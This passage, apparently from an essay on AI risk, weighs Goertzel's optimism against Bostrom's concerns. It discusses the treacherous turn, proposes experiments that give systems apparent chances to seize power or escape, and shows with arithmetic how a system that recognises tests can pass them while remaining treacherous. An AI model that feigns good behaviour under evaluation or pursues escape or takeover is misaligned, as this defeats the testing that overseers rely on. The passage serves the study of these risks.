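But machines like that are hardly safer for people. If the machines that design the most powerful successors win, their concern for humans will last only as long as it helps them win, as with Moravec's Exes. Goertzel agreed that a machine allowed to modify itself freely would probably drift from its original friendly goals, and partly agreed that its later goals would have little to do with human values. He was more pessimistic on this point than Bostrom had been in 2003. His optimism depends on the hope that machines that no longer share human values still won't wipe people out. He suggested that they might go somewhere people can't detect and leave humanity alone, but admitted that nobody can know.

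Goertzel was right that uncertainty doesn't justify assigning disaster a high probability, but it doesn't justify a low one either. Friendliness could be a sensible precondition even if disaster is only possible. Few people would board an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing. Somebody who accepts Bostrom's 2026 arithmetic might board it anyway if it were the only way to reach a hospital. How much risk is acceptable therefore depends partly on whose lives count, and experiments can't settle that question.

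### Evidence that would decide between them

The likelihood of disaster, by contrast, depends largely on facts that people can investigate. Kurzweil's hope requires people to remain useful partners for a long time after machines match them. Researchers can test this in each field by comparing the best machines working alone with the best teams of people and machines. Merging is a realistic plan if people still improve the results years after a machine has overtaken them. But if they soon only slow the machine down, as they now mostly do in chess, there will be strong pressure to leave them out.

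The important evidence for judging Goertzel's view concerns what Bostrom called the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes when it is strong enough to win. Goertzel thought researchers could study systems below human level to learn what conditions produce such turns and whether a closer relationship between an AI and its makers prevents them. Researchers could give a series of increasingly capable systems what look like real opportunities to seize power or escape. If betrayal became rarer as the systems improved, and well-taught systems hardly ever attempted it, the results would strongly support Goertzel's optimism. They would strongly support Bostrom's fear if betrayal became more common, or if teaching only made the systems better at hiding it.

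A clean test record is convincing only if the system can't tell that it is being tested. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or treacherous, and that a safe one always passes while a treacherous one fails each test half the time. After five passes, the probability that the system is treacherous falls to 1 in 33. But if a treacherous system recognises every test and passes it by behaving well, the probability stays at one half however many tests it passes. Bostrom leaves this problem out of his 2026 model of safety testing, because he assumes that more dangerous systems fail more often. Researchers would therefore need some independent check, such as a way to read a system's aims from its internal workings.

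A third kind of experiment would test whether values survive redesign. Researchers could have a well-behaved system train its successor, have that successor train the next, and measure how the values change over many generations. Bostrom's 2003 argument implies that a system with a clear goal will try to pass it on intact, while Goertzel's implies that values will drift. If the values last, the main task is to get the first system right. If they drift, even a perfectly Friendly first machine would not be enough, and the optimists would need evidence that machines with other values leave people alone.
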